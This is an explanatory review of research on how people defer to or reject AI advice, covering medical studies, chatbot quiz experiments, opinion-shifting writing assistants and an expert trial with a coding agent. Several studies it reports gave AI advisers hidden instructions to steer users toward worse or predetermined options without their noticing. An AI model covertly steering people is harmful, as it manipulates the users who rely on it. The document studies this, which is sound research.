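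Much of the disagreement comes from whether the loss is averaged over all cases or only those with wrong advice. Dratsch and colleagues did not measure how well the radiologists rated the mislabelled mammograms without AI, so the unaided scores used here are guesses. Suppose the inexperienced radiologists would have rated 60% of them correctly on their own. They got 20% right with the wrong suggestions, a drop of 40 percentage points, but only 12 of the 40 mammograms were mislabelled. Averaged over all 40, the drop is 12 points. If very experienced radiologists would have got 75% right alone, the same calculation gives a drop of about 9 points. Both figures are fairly close to the pathologists' 7%, although the radiologists' result had looked ten times worse.

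The pathologists' 7% also leaves out a good deal of the AI's influence, because it includes a change only if the expert's estimate crossed the 25% line. If the true value was 40%, the AI predicted 70% and the expert moved from 40% to 55%, the advice made the estimate worse, but the answer still counts as correct. The wound care task left no room for such partial shifts because participants had to decide whether or not maceration was present.

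*The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a study of residents assessing breast imaging cases, uses an even broader definition, counting any response that matches the AI's wrong category or management plan as automation bias. Unlike the count of negative consultations, this includes residents who would have made the same mistake alone. The two definitions give similar rates on an easy task, because nearly everyone starts out right, but they can give very different rates on a hard one.

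Some of the variation comes from differences between the studies other than how researchers count. The radiologists first saw ten correct suggestions in a row, which gave them reason to trust the system, and the participants in the wound study had no warning that the AI might be wrong. Qazi's physicians had spent 20 hours learning to be critical of LLMs and could ignore the advice altogether. In *Pediatric Autism Diagnosis Accuracy and Confidence*, clinicians were right 62.5% of the time when a decision support system suggested the correct diagnosis and 40.0% when it didn't, a far smaller gap than in mammography. Clinicians may remain unsure about autism cases even with correct advice, which limits how much it can help.

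Experience also explains part of it. Less experienced or less qualified clinicians were easier to mislead in the mammography, aneurysm and wound studies. Among the pathologists, more than half of whom had over 15 years' experience, reliance on the AI was 0.06 lower for each step up a four-level scale of experience. The difference between the least and most experienced groups was 0.18 on a scale from 0 to 1. But this measure includes reliance on correct predictions as well as wrong ones, and Rosbach and colleagues warn that experienced pathologists may also make too little use of accurate advice. The very experienced radiologists, however, accepted correct suggestions as often as their less experienced colleagues did.

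The experimenters also gave far more wrong advice than a useful diagnostic system should. Qazi's physicians lost an estimated 28 points in each case with wrong advice, and one group got wrong advice in half its cases, for an average loss of 14 points. If the AI were wrong in one case out of 20, and the physicians reacted to its errors in the same way, their average loss would be 1.4 points. They might react worse, because people tend to check a reliable system less. But even if they lost twice as much in each case with wrong advice, the average loss would be under 3 points, which good advice in the other 19 cases could easily outweigh.

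## How far do people defer to chatbots and AI agents?

The physicians in Qazi's study could check the flawed recommendations against a written case, but people who ask a chatbot an everyday question often have nothing to check the answer against and may be asking because they don't know the answer. Experiments published in 2026 tested how people respond to a chatbot's wrong answers. A trial from the same year tested how far experts follow an AI agent when more than one answer is defensible.

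### Answering instead of saying "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments with 3,132 people recruited online. Each person got six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated *Momo*, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose details that online text rarely mentions, because an LLM trained mostly on that text would tend to make up an answer.

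Some participants had no AI, while others could press a button to see an answer from the LLM Step 3.5 Flash, which was almost always wrong on these questions. In the table, "no answer" covers "I don't know", blanks and random typing. "Paid" means participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining.

| Experiment | No answer, without AI | No answer, with AI | Correct, without AI | Correct, with AI |
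|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | 36% | 6% | – | – |
| 1b | 44% | 3% | – | – |
| 2, unpaid | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| 2, paid | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| 3, unpaid | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| 3, paid | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| 4, unpaid | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
| 4, paid | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People with access to the AI almost stopped declining to answer. They also became more confident in experiment 2, the only one that measured confidence. On a scale from 0 to 100, average confidence rose from 30 without AI to 76 with it when no money was at stake, and from 38 to 74 when money was at stake.

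The fall in correct answers is stronger evidence of deference than the fall in "I don't know" answers. Across the unpaid groups, the share of correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2%, so the AI led people to miss about two-thirds of the questions they would otherwise have got right. If people had used the AI only where they were stuck, wrong answers would have replaced "I don't know" answers, and the share of correct answers would not have changed.

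In experiment 4, the AI's answer appeared automatically, as AI summaries now do in search engines. The results were close to those of experiment 3, where participants had to request the answer. But unpaid participants in experiment 3 requested advice on 88% of the questions, so they saw most of the advice anyway. Accuracy in the unpaid groups was slightly lower when the advice appeared automatically (7% against 11%). Because each experiment recruited its own participants, such a small difference is weak evidence that unrequested advice lowers accuracy more than requested advice does.

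Paying for accuracy helped somewhat. In experiment 3, paid participants requested advice on 76% of the questions, compared with 88% for unpaid participants. They also declined to answer more often and got more right. Payment made no difference to the accuracy of people without AI in experiments 3 and 4, so it probably worked by making people overrule the AI's answers rather than by improving their memory of the films. A bonus made no clear difference in the emissions experiment, but only the best tenth of workers could win it, whereas here participants gained or lost money on every answer.

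Even so, paid participants lost money by following the AI. On these terms, answering makes sense only if you think you are more likely to be right than wrong. At the averages for experiment 3, someone without AI would lose about 3 cents over the six questions, and someone with AI would lose about 36 cents.

### What can questions that the AI gets wrong show?

Marcoccia and colleagues argue that people who stopped saying "I don't know" can't have been sensibly delegating to a reliable tool, because the advice was usually wrong. But the participants did not know that the researchers had picked questions on which the model would fail, and they got no sign during the experiment of when it had. If their own chatbots usually answered factual questions correctly, they had some reason to expect the same here. We wouldn't call it a bias if someone stopped saying "I don't know" because they had looked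 up a film in an encyclopedia.

Much of this deference may have been reasonable under Fok and Weld's "strategy-graded" standard, which judges reliance by what a person could have expected. The stricter definition of automation bias also requires contradictory information, which participants could have had only from their memory of the films. The lost correct answers suggest that some of them did remember, or would have guessed correctly, but deferred to the AI. But deferring isn't obviously unreasonable if you vaguely recall a green turtle and a normally reliable source says it is brown.

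The experiments show that people have little protection when a chatbot is wrong about something they can't easily check, but not whether chatbots make people less accurate in general, because no participant had a reliable adviser. When Marcoccia and colleagues tried GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash on the same questions, all three failed on the hardest one but often got the others right. A participant who copied a model that was right half the time would have scored 50%, nearly twice the unaided average. The headline of Constantin's (2026) news report, *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident*, leaves out that the experimenters chose the questions so that the AI would fail.

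An experiment with more ordinary advice had more mixed results. The Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports on 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States who worked through four scenarios that tempt people into well-known errors, such as spending more on a failing project because they have already spent so much. Some had no AI, some could click for its advice, some saw the advice by default, and some saw advice that encouraged them to reflect. The AI could reduce people's biases, but its effect depended on its design and on the bias tested.

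### "Cognitive surrender"

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people both right and wrong advice. Their three experiments had 1,372 participants and 9,593 individual answers. The questions came from an adapted version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles that tend to prompt a quick wrong answer. In one well-known puzzle of this kind, a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake in 48 days. Many people say it took 24 days to cover half the lake, but the answer is 47.

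Shaw and Nave tested whether people would adopt a chatbot's answers with little scrutiny, in place of both their intuition and their own reasoning. They call this "cognitive surrender" and distinguish it from using a calculator for one step of a problem. Some participants worked on puzzles alone. Others could consult a chatbot, which followed hidden instructions to answer some puzzles correctly and others incorrectly.

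In the first experiment, access to the chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points when the chatbot's answer was right and lowered accuracy by 15 points when it was wrong. The effect size that Shaw and Nave report implies that people solved roughly 45% of the puzzles correctly alone, 70% when the chatbot was right and 30% when it was wrong. People opened the chatbot on only a little over half of the puzzles, and these figures include the puzzles on which they never opened it. When they consulted it, they followed about 93% of its right answers and about 80% of its wrong ones.

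In signal detection terms, this gives a *d′* of about 0.6, meaning people were only slightly able to tell wrong answers from right ones, and a criterion of about 1.2, meaning they were very reluctant to object. They were also more confident after using the chatbot, even when it had misled them.

Shaw and Nave's 80% is far higher than the figure from the pooled datasets of Berger and colleagues, in which people took wrong advice in only 20% of the cases where it contradicted their own answer. Part of the gap arises because the 20% covers people who already had a different answer, while the 80% covers people who chose to ask for advice, many presumably because they were stuck. Some of them would have made the same mistake without it.

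Participants still gained from the chatbot overall. The 25-point gain from correct advice and the 15-point loss from wrong advice would cancel out if the chatbot were wrong about 62% of the time. At an error rate of 5%, the same effects would raise average accuracy by 23 points. People might follow a more reliable chatbot more readily, which would increase both the gain and the loss.

The second experiment added time pressure, and the third added payment for each correct answer and feedback on whether the answer was right. Payment and feedback made people somewhat better at resisting wrong answers, but a faulty chatbot still lowered their accuracy. Because the third experiment introduced both at once, it can't show whether people tried harder for the money or learned from the feedback that the chatbot made mistakes. Learning from feedback would fit Parasuraman and Manzey's theory, in which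 noticing a failure makes people more watchful. If that is the explanation, the effect may not carry over to everyday use, where people often never find out that an answer was wrong.

The word "surrender" describes a state of mind, but the experiments mainly recorded answers. Someone who copies "24 days" without reading the chatbot's reasoning produces the same data as someone who reads it carefully and finds it convincing. People may also have been right to expect a good answer, because modern chatbots handle short puzzles well. The case for automation bias is still stronger here than with the film questions, because people could have checked the answer themselves. They had no way to work out the colour of a turtle, but they could test "24 days" by working out that a patch covering half the lake on day 24 would cover all of it on day 25.

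People who trusted AI more, enjoyed effortful thinking less or scored lower on a measure of reasoning ability were more likely to follow the chatbot. These are correlations, and the one with reasoning ability could arise without automation bias, because people who find such puzzles hard have more to gain by taking advice.

Shaw and Nave also propose that AI is a third system of thought, alongside fast intuition and slow deliberation. According to Wharton Executive Education's (2026) summary of their view, this "System 3" now influences decisions as much as the other two. The theory isn't needed to explain their results. Advice from a maths teacher who was right on some puzzles and wrong on others might well have produced the same pattern, but the experiments didn't test this, because no group was told the advice came from a teacher. Marcoccia and colleagues object more narrowly that Shaw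 and Nave measured whether people were right or wrong but not whether they would rather have given no answer.

### Opinions are harder to score

The writing experiment that the Report cites, published by Maurice Jakesch and colleagues in 2023, used GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020. The researchers asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant that suggested text as they typed. The researchers had set up the assistant to argue either that social media is good or that it is bad. Posts written with the assistant leaned towards the view it was set up to promote, and so did the writers' answers in a survey afterwards.

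A later paper by Sterling Williams-Ceci, Jakesch and colleagues found the same effect in two experiments with 2,582 people, on issues such as the death penalty and standardised testing. The shift was larger when suggestions appeared during writing than when people only read similar arguments, so exposure to the arguments can't explain all of it. Most participants did not notice that the suggestions were biased, and warning them made no clear difference. These replications are useful but not independent, because several of the same researchers ran them.

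An assistant can shift your opinion without leading you to accept a factual error. Suppose it tells you that a country abolished the death penalty in 1985, when the country did so in 1995. If you repeat the date, you now believe something that a reference book could show to be false. But if the assistant suggests that wrongful convictions can't be put right after an execution, and you become a little more opposed to executions, you may have learned nothing false, so there is no error to count as overreliance.

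This is still worrying, because people did not know that the assistant favored one side, and a company that set one assistant's leanings could nudge millions of writers in the same direction. Even if no one makes a mistake, this threatens what the Report calls authenticity, which means that people's values and motives are their own.

In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people rated their options in everyday decisions before and after talking to an AI adviser. The decisions included which fitness tracker to buy and how to handle a fight with a close friend. Some advisers had hidden instructions to promote an option that the researchers had designed to be worse. Preferences shifted towards the worse options by up to 38 percentage points in financial decisions and 20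 in emotional ones, and between 76% and 87% of people still called those advisers helpful. Calling these options worse depends on accepting the researchers' ranking, which is easier for fictional fitness trackers than for ways of treating a friend.

### Experts working with an agent

An AI agent carries out a task over many steps, for example by writing code, running it and fixing what fails. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a common assumption that in this kind of work, the agent does the labour and the expert makes the decisions that matter. Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin (2026), in *Who’s Aligned to Whom?*, tested this assumption with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that tries to work out what caused a change.

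The practitioners acted as lead analysts for a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advice service for its members. They had to estimate how much the service improved productivity, then recommend extending it to every farm or closing it. The effect was hard to estimate because farms chose whether to join, and those that joined may have been better run to begin with. According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, the cooperative's board wanted an improvement of about 3% to 4%.

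Each analyst worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, running Claude Opus 4.8. They faced four decisions on which competent analysts could differ. For example, they could measure productivity as crop yield per hectare or as yield relative to operating costs, and they could compare farms after adjusting for existing differences or compare how much each group changed over time (Turner, 2026, *AI advice and expert judgment*).

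A coin flip determined which side the agent would favour in each decision and in the final recommendation. The analysts didn't know this. According to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German article on the study, the agent had hidden instructions to argue for its side honestly, not to falsify data, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

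### Measuring deference when no answer is wrong

The usual measures don't work in this setting. The share of wrong advice accepted can't be calculated because there are no wrong recommendations, which leaves a denominator of zero. A negative consultation counts as one only if the person abandons a correct first answer. Sensitivity, *d′*, can be calculated only when some advice is right and some is wrong. The switch rate and the weight of advice can be calculated without a right answer, but not without the person's first answer, and an agent may propose a method before the analyst has thought of one.

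Herdağdelen and colleagues got round this by using the coin flip. For two options, A and B, they calculated

effect of the agent's lean = share choosing A when the agent favours A − share choosing A when it favours B

Suppose analysts ignore the agent and 70% of them prefer yield per hectare. Then 70% choose it whichever way the coin lands, and the effect is zero. The analysts as a group agree with the agent 70% of the time when it recommends yield per hectare and 30% of the time when it recommends the other measure, which averages 50%. Chance agreement is therefore 50%, even when one option is more popular.

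The analysts sided with the agent 86% of the time. They chose an option in about 86% of cases when the agent favoured it and about 14% when it favoured the alternative, an effect of 72 percentage points.

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | *p* |
|---|---|---|
| Choice on the four analytical decisions | +72 points | < 0.001 |
| Final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
| Recommending a policy that didn't fit the analyst's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |
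| Switching sides after already taking one | +53 points | < 0.001 |

In the last row, analysts who had already chosen a side were 53 percentage points more likely to switch when the agent disagreed with them than when it agreed. So these analysts were not just taking the first reasonable suggestion for lack of a view.

The agent's direct effect on the final recommendation was smaller and could be due to chance. With only 50 recommendations, the trial could reliably detect only a large effect, so the result doesn't show that analysts ignored the agent at that stage. They may have needed it less because they already had an estimate and the board had set a threshold.

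But the agent had already helped to shape the estimate. If the advice service raised harvests and costs together, it might pass the board's test when measured by yield per hectare but fail when measured by yield relative to costs. An analyst who let the agent choose the measure, and then applied the threshold independently, would still have reached a conclusion that depended on a coin toss. In line with this, the agent's leanings on the four analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the final recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. Herdağdelen and colleagues label this analysis exploratory, and with so few people, some of the improvement may be luck.

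### Whose decision was it?

Afterwards, more than half of the analysts rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. They recalled most of their decisions accurately, and their sense of ownership was partly justified. They had weighed an estimate against a threshold and made the final call, and the trial found no clear evidence that the agent's opinion overrode the estimate. But they seem to have been less aware of how much the earlier choices had determined the recommendation.

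When Herdağdelen and colleagues asked them to justify their choices, 77% repeated arguments that the agent had made, some nearly word for word. Only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. People may do this honestly and after thinking the arguments through. If a colleague persuades you to measure yield per hectare, you will probably explain the choice by talking about hectares, not the colleague. But this makes the work harder to audit, because a manager who hears an analyst give a sound explanation for a decision learns very little about who made it.

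Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or just went along. Both are plausible. The agent made the best honest case for one side, and people who hear only one side of a balanced question often come to agree with it. The agent also did the programming, so going along was less work than arguing. The trial had no group that worked with a human assistant whose opinions were set by a coin flip, so it shows strong deference to an AI but not automation bias in the strict sense.

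The researchers have close ties to Anthropic, which makes the agent they tested. Joren and Tamkin work there, Herdağdelen belonged to its fellows programme, and the company published the paper on its own website. The main finding is unflattering to a company that sells agents to professionals, although it does make the agent look persuasive. According to KIberblick, the researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis after seeing the results. Registering late matters little for an effect as large as 72 points in a study with random assignment, but it matters more for the borderline results. A replication by outside researchers, using another company's agent, would be more useful than further analysis of these 50 people.

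The agent also seems to have made the work better. IT之家 reports that 55% of analyses done without AI had serious flaws in method or code, compared with 6% of those done with it, and that the median time was 65 minutes with AI and 90 without. All 50 analysts in the trial had an agent, so the unaided analyses must have come from other people, who may have differed in skill or effort, but a difference that large would still be hard to dismiss. An organisation could reasonably accept an agent's influence on debatable choices if it meant far fewer outright mistakes.

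IT之家 also reports that neither research experience nor self-rated expertise reliably protected the analysts. A sample of 50 people is too small to rule out a moderate benefit, however. Expertise did seem to help in *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), in which 20 professionals thought aloud while using an agent for a data-science test from a company's hiring process. Those who delegated more finished more of the test but were more likely to submit invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and examined the agent's output, and finished less as a result.

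The studies are small, but their results are compatible. If a solution is invalid, an expert can find the error. When both options are defensible, an expert who carefully checks the agent's reasoning will find it sound, and may have no reason to look for the equally good case for the other option.

Following an agent on such a question does no obvious harm when one analyst does it, but it might when many analysts follow the same agent. When several teams study the same data and disagree, readers can see that the conclusion depends on debatable choices. If ten teams face one such choice and each is equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten agree is about 0.2%. If they all use an agent with the same leaning, and each follows it 86% of the time, the chance rises to about 22%. Readers would naturally take ten matching results as strong confirmation, even though the teams had in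 effect consulted the same adviser.

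## When do people reject AI advice that is right?

People deferred to chatbots and agents a great deal in these recent experiments, but older research finds that people also ignore correct advice from machines. That mistake can be just as harmful. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS Vincennes, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. In their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected its output.

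### Aversion and appreciation

According to *AI Receptivity or AI Adoption Breadth?* (2026), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey found in 2015 that people abandon an algorithm after seeing it make mistakes, even when it outperforms the human alternative. They called this algorithm aversion. For example, a manager whose sales forecasting software is off by 10% in an average month might drop it after one bad forecast and go back to their own guesses, which are off by 15% on average.

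In 2019 Jennifer Logg and colleagues reported the reverse, which they called algorithm appreciation. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) defines it as being more likely to follow advice from an algorithm than identical advice from a person. The two findings are compatible, since someone may trust a new program until they see it fail. Appreciation is not necessarily a bias if algorithms make better estimates.

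*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), a meta-analysis by Xin Qin, Jackson Lu and colleagues, pools 163 studies with about 82,000 participants to try to reconcile findings that people resist AI with findings that they favour it. It finds that people prefer AI to humans only if they think the AI is more capable and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. That preference is small (0.27 standard deviations). Otherwise people prefer humans, by 0.50 standard deviations. MIT's *How we really judge AI* (2025) gives fraud detection as a task where people tend to favour AI, and therapy and job interviews as tasks where they resist it.

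A preference for human advisers is only indirect evidence that people reject correct AI advice. A patient may prefer a human doctor but still accept an AI's diagnosis when it is the only one available. To test directly whether people reject correct advice, researchers have to give it to them and record whether they follow it. The preference for humans also seems to be fading. Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025), in *Not all AI is created equal*, pooled two decades of experiments on consumers and found an average aversion to AI of 0.21 standard deviations, but almost none in the most recent years. The aversion was also smaller in more realistic experiments.

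### Identifying aircraft in nine countries

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested how about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, responded to advice when identifying aircraft. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's, using features such as the shape of its wings and tail. They then received advice from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether they described its source as extensively tested or still in training.

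Participants changed their answers in 23% of the rounds with advice. The table shows how often they did so after advice from the AI, by background in AI. The percentages are estimates from a statistical model.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity (such as following the news) | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge (two quiz questions) | 22% | 25% | 16% |
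| Experience (programming, using AI tools) | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| **All three combined** | **20%** | **25%** | **16%** |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret the curve as showing aversion to AI among people who know almost nothing about it, automation bias among those who know a little, and better judgment among those who know a lot. They compare this pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which beginners overestimate their understanding.

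Like any switch rate, the curve can't establish this by itself, because people at the peak may have been too trusting or may have accepted more good advice than everyone else. The right-hand end of the curve is also uncertain, because very few participants knew much about AI, and only 25 answered both quiz questions fully correctly.

A separate analysis of accuracy gives better evidence that knowing about AI may help people who can't rely on their own skill at the task. Among people who had done badly in practice, those with little background in AI used its advice correctly about 50% of the time, compared with nearly 70% for those with the most background.

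People in the experiment showed no general preference for machines. They changed their answers most often for the human analyst when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, but more often for the AI when the researchers described the adviser as still in training. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may expect even a half-trained algorithm to be better than a half-trained analyst.

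### Why cadets followed so little wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues later gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were also 25 or younger and had been to university. The comparison used only the easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice.

| | Public | Cadets |
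|---|---|---|
| Easier rounds with AI advice | 1,592 | 516 |
| Changed a right answer to match wrong advice | 143 (9.0%) | 20 (3.9%) |
| Counted as rejecting right advice | 718 (45.1%) | 229 (44.4%) |

The 9.0% and 3.9% are low partly because of their denominators, 1,592 and 516, which match the number of easier rounds in which people received any AI advice, right or wrong. Only about half of that advice was wrong. When Kahn and colleagues analysed the rounds with wrong advice separately and adjusted for differences between the groups, they estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

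Even those figures include rounds in which participants had made the same mistake as the AI, so they had no right answer to abandon. In practice rounds, the public identified 52% of aircraft correctly and the cadets 77%. If their first answers in the experiment were right as often as in practice, wrong advice led the public to abandon about 35% of their right answers and the cadets about 10%. These estimates are rough because the practice rounds had no time limit.

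Participants had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice, and the screen reminded them of that answer, which may have made them more reluctant to change it.

The figures for rejecting right advice, by contrast, look too high. If about half the advice was right, the cadets "rejected" right advice in 229 of roughly 258 rounds, or 89%, which seems implausible for people who are good at the task. The count probably includes everyone who kept their answer after receiving right advice, even those whose answer already matched it. Judging by the practice scores, about 200 of the cadets' 229 rejections would be such matches, leaving about 30 real rejections, compared with 20 cases of accepting wrong advice.

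Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were far more prone to algorithm aversion than to automation bias. On the adjusted figures, when the AI contradicted the cadets, they accepted about half of its right advice and a tenth of its wrong advice, so they appear to have been fairly good at telling the two apart. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that people who keep their answer may be confident in it rather than distrustful of the AI.

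There is stronger evidence that the groups differed in how often they accepted wrong advice, since that difference held after adjustment for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. Its cause is less clear. The academy teaches cadets about AI and about decisions under pressure, which might explain it, but background in AI did not predict who followed wrong advice. Timing could also have played a part, because the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become common. Fewer than half of the invited cadets took part, and they may have been more diligent than the rest.

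### Accepting the advice that fits

People don't treat all advice from the same source equally. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), in *Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making*, use the term "selective adherence" for following an algorithm's advice when it matches a stereotype. For example, a benefits official might accept a fraud warning about an immigrant but look for reasons to dismiss the same warning about someone else.

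Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, two with citizens and one with civil servants. To test for automation bias, they measured whether people followed a prediction more when it came from an algorithm than when an equivalent one came from a human expert, in cases where other information gave them reason to doubt it. They found no evidence of greater deference to the algorithm in any experiment. In one experiment, citizens were more likely to follow advice that fitted a group stereotype, but this was equally true of advice from the human expert.

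The civil servants did not show selective adherence. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc surveyed them soon after a scandal in which Dutch authorities used a discriminatory algorithm that helped to wrongly label families as benefit fraudsters. They suggest that the scandal had made officials more alert to the problem. This is plausible, but they had no group of civil servants surveyed before the scandal for comparison.

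An average acceptance rate can hide selective adherence. If an official accepts 80% of fraud warnings about one group and 40% of an equal number about another, the 60% average might look like healthy scepticism, even though the official would be accepting too many false warnings about the first group and missing real fraud in the second.

Experts can be selective about AI advice for reasons other than prejudice. In *Asymmetric Algorithm Aversion*, a set of studies on investment decisions, whether finance professionals accepted AI advice depended on what the advice was. They thought AI could handle explicit knowledge, such as published figures, but doubted that it could handle tacit knowledge, which people gain through experience.

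### Why GPT-4 did so little for physicians

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, ran what may be the best-known trial in which people seemed to waste an AI's ability. They gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six vignettes. Half could use GPT-4 as well as their usual reference sources, and the rest had only those sources. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

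Goh and colleagues' trial did not measure how often the physicians received correct advice or what they did with it, so it doesn't show that they saw the right answers and dismissed them. *Augmentation or erosion?* lists dismissing correct suggestions as one of several untested explanations, along with poor prompting and anchoring on a first impression.

Differences in prompting could explain much of this. When GPT-4 worked alone, the researchers gave it each case with instructions that they had refined over several attempts. The physicians had to write their own, and 29 of the 50 had never used an LLM or used one less than once a month. Some may have asked vague questions and received vague answers, in which case they had no correct advice to reject.

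The scoring may also have favoured the model. The answer form was much like the one in Qazi's trial, and physicians got credit for findings and next steps as well as for the right diagnosis. An LLM can completely fill in such a form in seconds, while a physician with ten minutes per case may leave out things they know. The model's 92% also comes from only three runs of the same six cases, so its lead over unaided physicians could be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

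Later trials have mostly found larger benefits.

| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 50 physicians | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| 70 clinicians with a purpose-built GPT system | 75% | 82% to 85% | 90% |
| 68 medical students, rheumatology cases | 32% | 78% | Lower than students with AI |

The trial with 70 clinicians, *From Tool to Teammate*, is the most informative about what went wrong in Goh's. Its AI diagnosed each case independently, then summarized where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician, so clinicians saw its opinion even if they were poor at prompting. Their scores were not significantly different from the AI's own, which suggests that the physicians in Goh's trial may never have seen much of the advice that would have improved their scores. Whether the clinician or the AI gave an opinion first made no significant difference.

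The medical students in *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* had far more to gain, because they got only a third of the diagnoses right without help. In another trial, described in *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, 92 physicians decided how to manage patients. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher but took about two minutes longer per case. But better answers on vignettes may not lead to healthier patients. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, a trial with 9,691 patients at Kenyan clinics, an LLM assistant did not significantly reduce the number of patients whose treatment failed.

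### Experts on their own tasks

Ordinary participants may show more automation bias than professionals because they have less reason to care. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) looked at experiments with explainable AI, which gives reasons for its recommendations. They count nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not, all four of which tested experts on tasks from their own work. Most of the nine used online workers with no stake in the outcome, or experts on unfamiliar tasks. Three of the nine tested experts on their own tasks and found much weaker evidence of bias.

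Ziadeh and Knoche conclude that much of the automation bias in the literature may come from participants who have no incentive to review the advice properly. But their list of nine studies includes one twice, and their breakdown of the nine adds up to ten. Counting studies also gives a small one that found no effect the same weight as a large one that found a clear effect. Experts on familiar tasks differ from online workers in skill as well as motivation, so comparing the two groups can't show whether skill or motivation protects the experts. Expertise doesn't give full protection either, since very experienced radiologists still made errors in the mammography experiment.

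### What people lose by overruling a better adviser

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, compared people working with AI to people alone and AI alone. People working with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.23 standard deviations.

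The result depended on who was stronger to begin with. When people were better than the AI, the combination beat both, by 0.46 standard deviations. When the AI was better, the combination fell short of the AI by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, a person saw the AI's output and made the final decision. For such decisions,

combined score = AI's score + wrong advice put right − right advice overruled

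If people using AI advice do worse than the AI alone, they must have rejected right advice more often than they corrected wrong advice. Vaccaro and colleagues describe two tasks, both from an experiment by Cabrera and colleagues, on which the AI was equally accurate.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

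In every 100 hotel reviews, people overruled the AI four more times when it was right than when it was wrong. In every 100 bird classifications, they corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 wrong answers. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. Someone who can barely tell a fake review from a real one has little basis for overruling an AI that usually can.

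This doesn't mean that people reject advice too often overall. Guo and colleagues' analysis showed that people can perform worse than the AI by following its advice at the right rate but in the wrong cases. The ten datasets that Berger, Analytis and colleagues pooled suggest that people both reject advice too often and follow it in the wrong cases.

The same team has since repeated the analysis for generative AI. In *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), AI agents found and read the studies and extracted 1,955 results from 420 papers. As before, people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations, but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI, by 0.35. The second figure rests on only 171 results because few experiments tested the AI alone. The researchers also checked just 30 papers at each stage of the agents' work. Still, the newer studies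 barely overlap with the older ones, so better models do not seem to have eliminated this shortfall.

### Which conditions favour which error

The table shows which way each condition seems to push people, but the evidence is much better for some rows than for others.

| Condition | Wrong advice accepted more | Right advice rejected more |
|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Little skill at the task | Professional distrust of algorithms |
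| Stakes | Nothing depends on the answer | The decision is personal or important |
| Difficulty | Hard or impossible to check | Seems easy enough to do alone |
| Confidence | Low | High, especially if unjustified |
| How the advice is shown | Adviser described as well tested | Adviser seen making mistakes |

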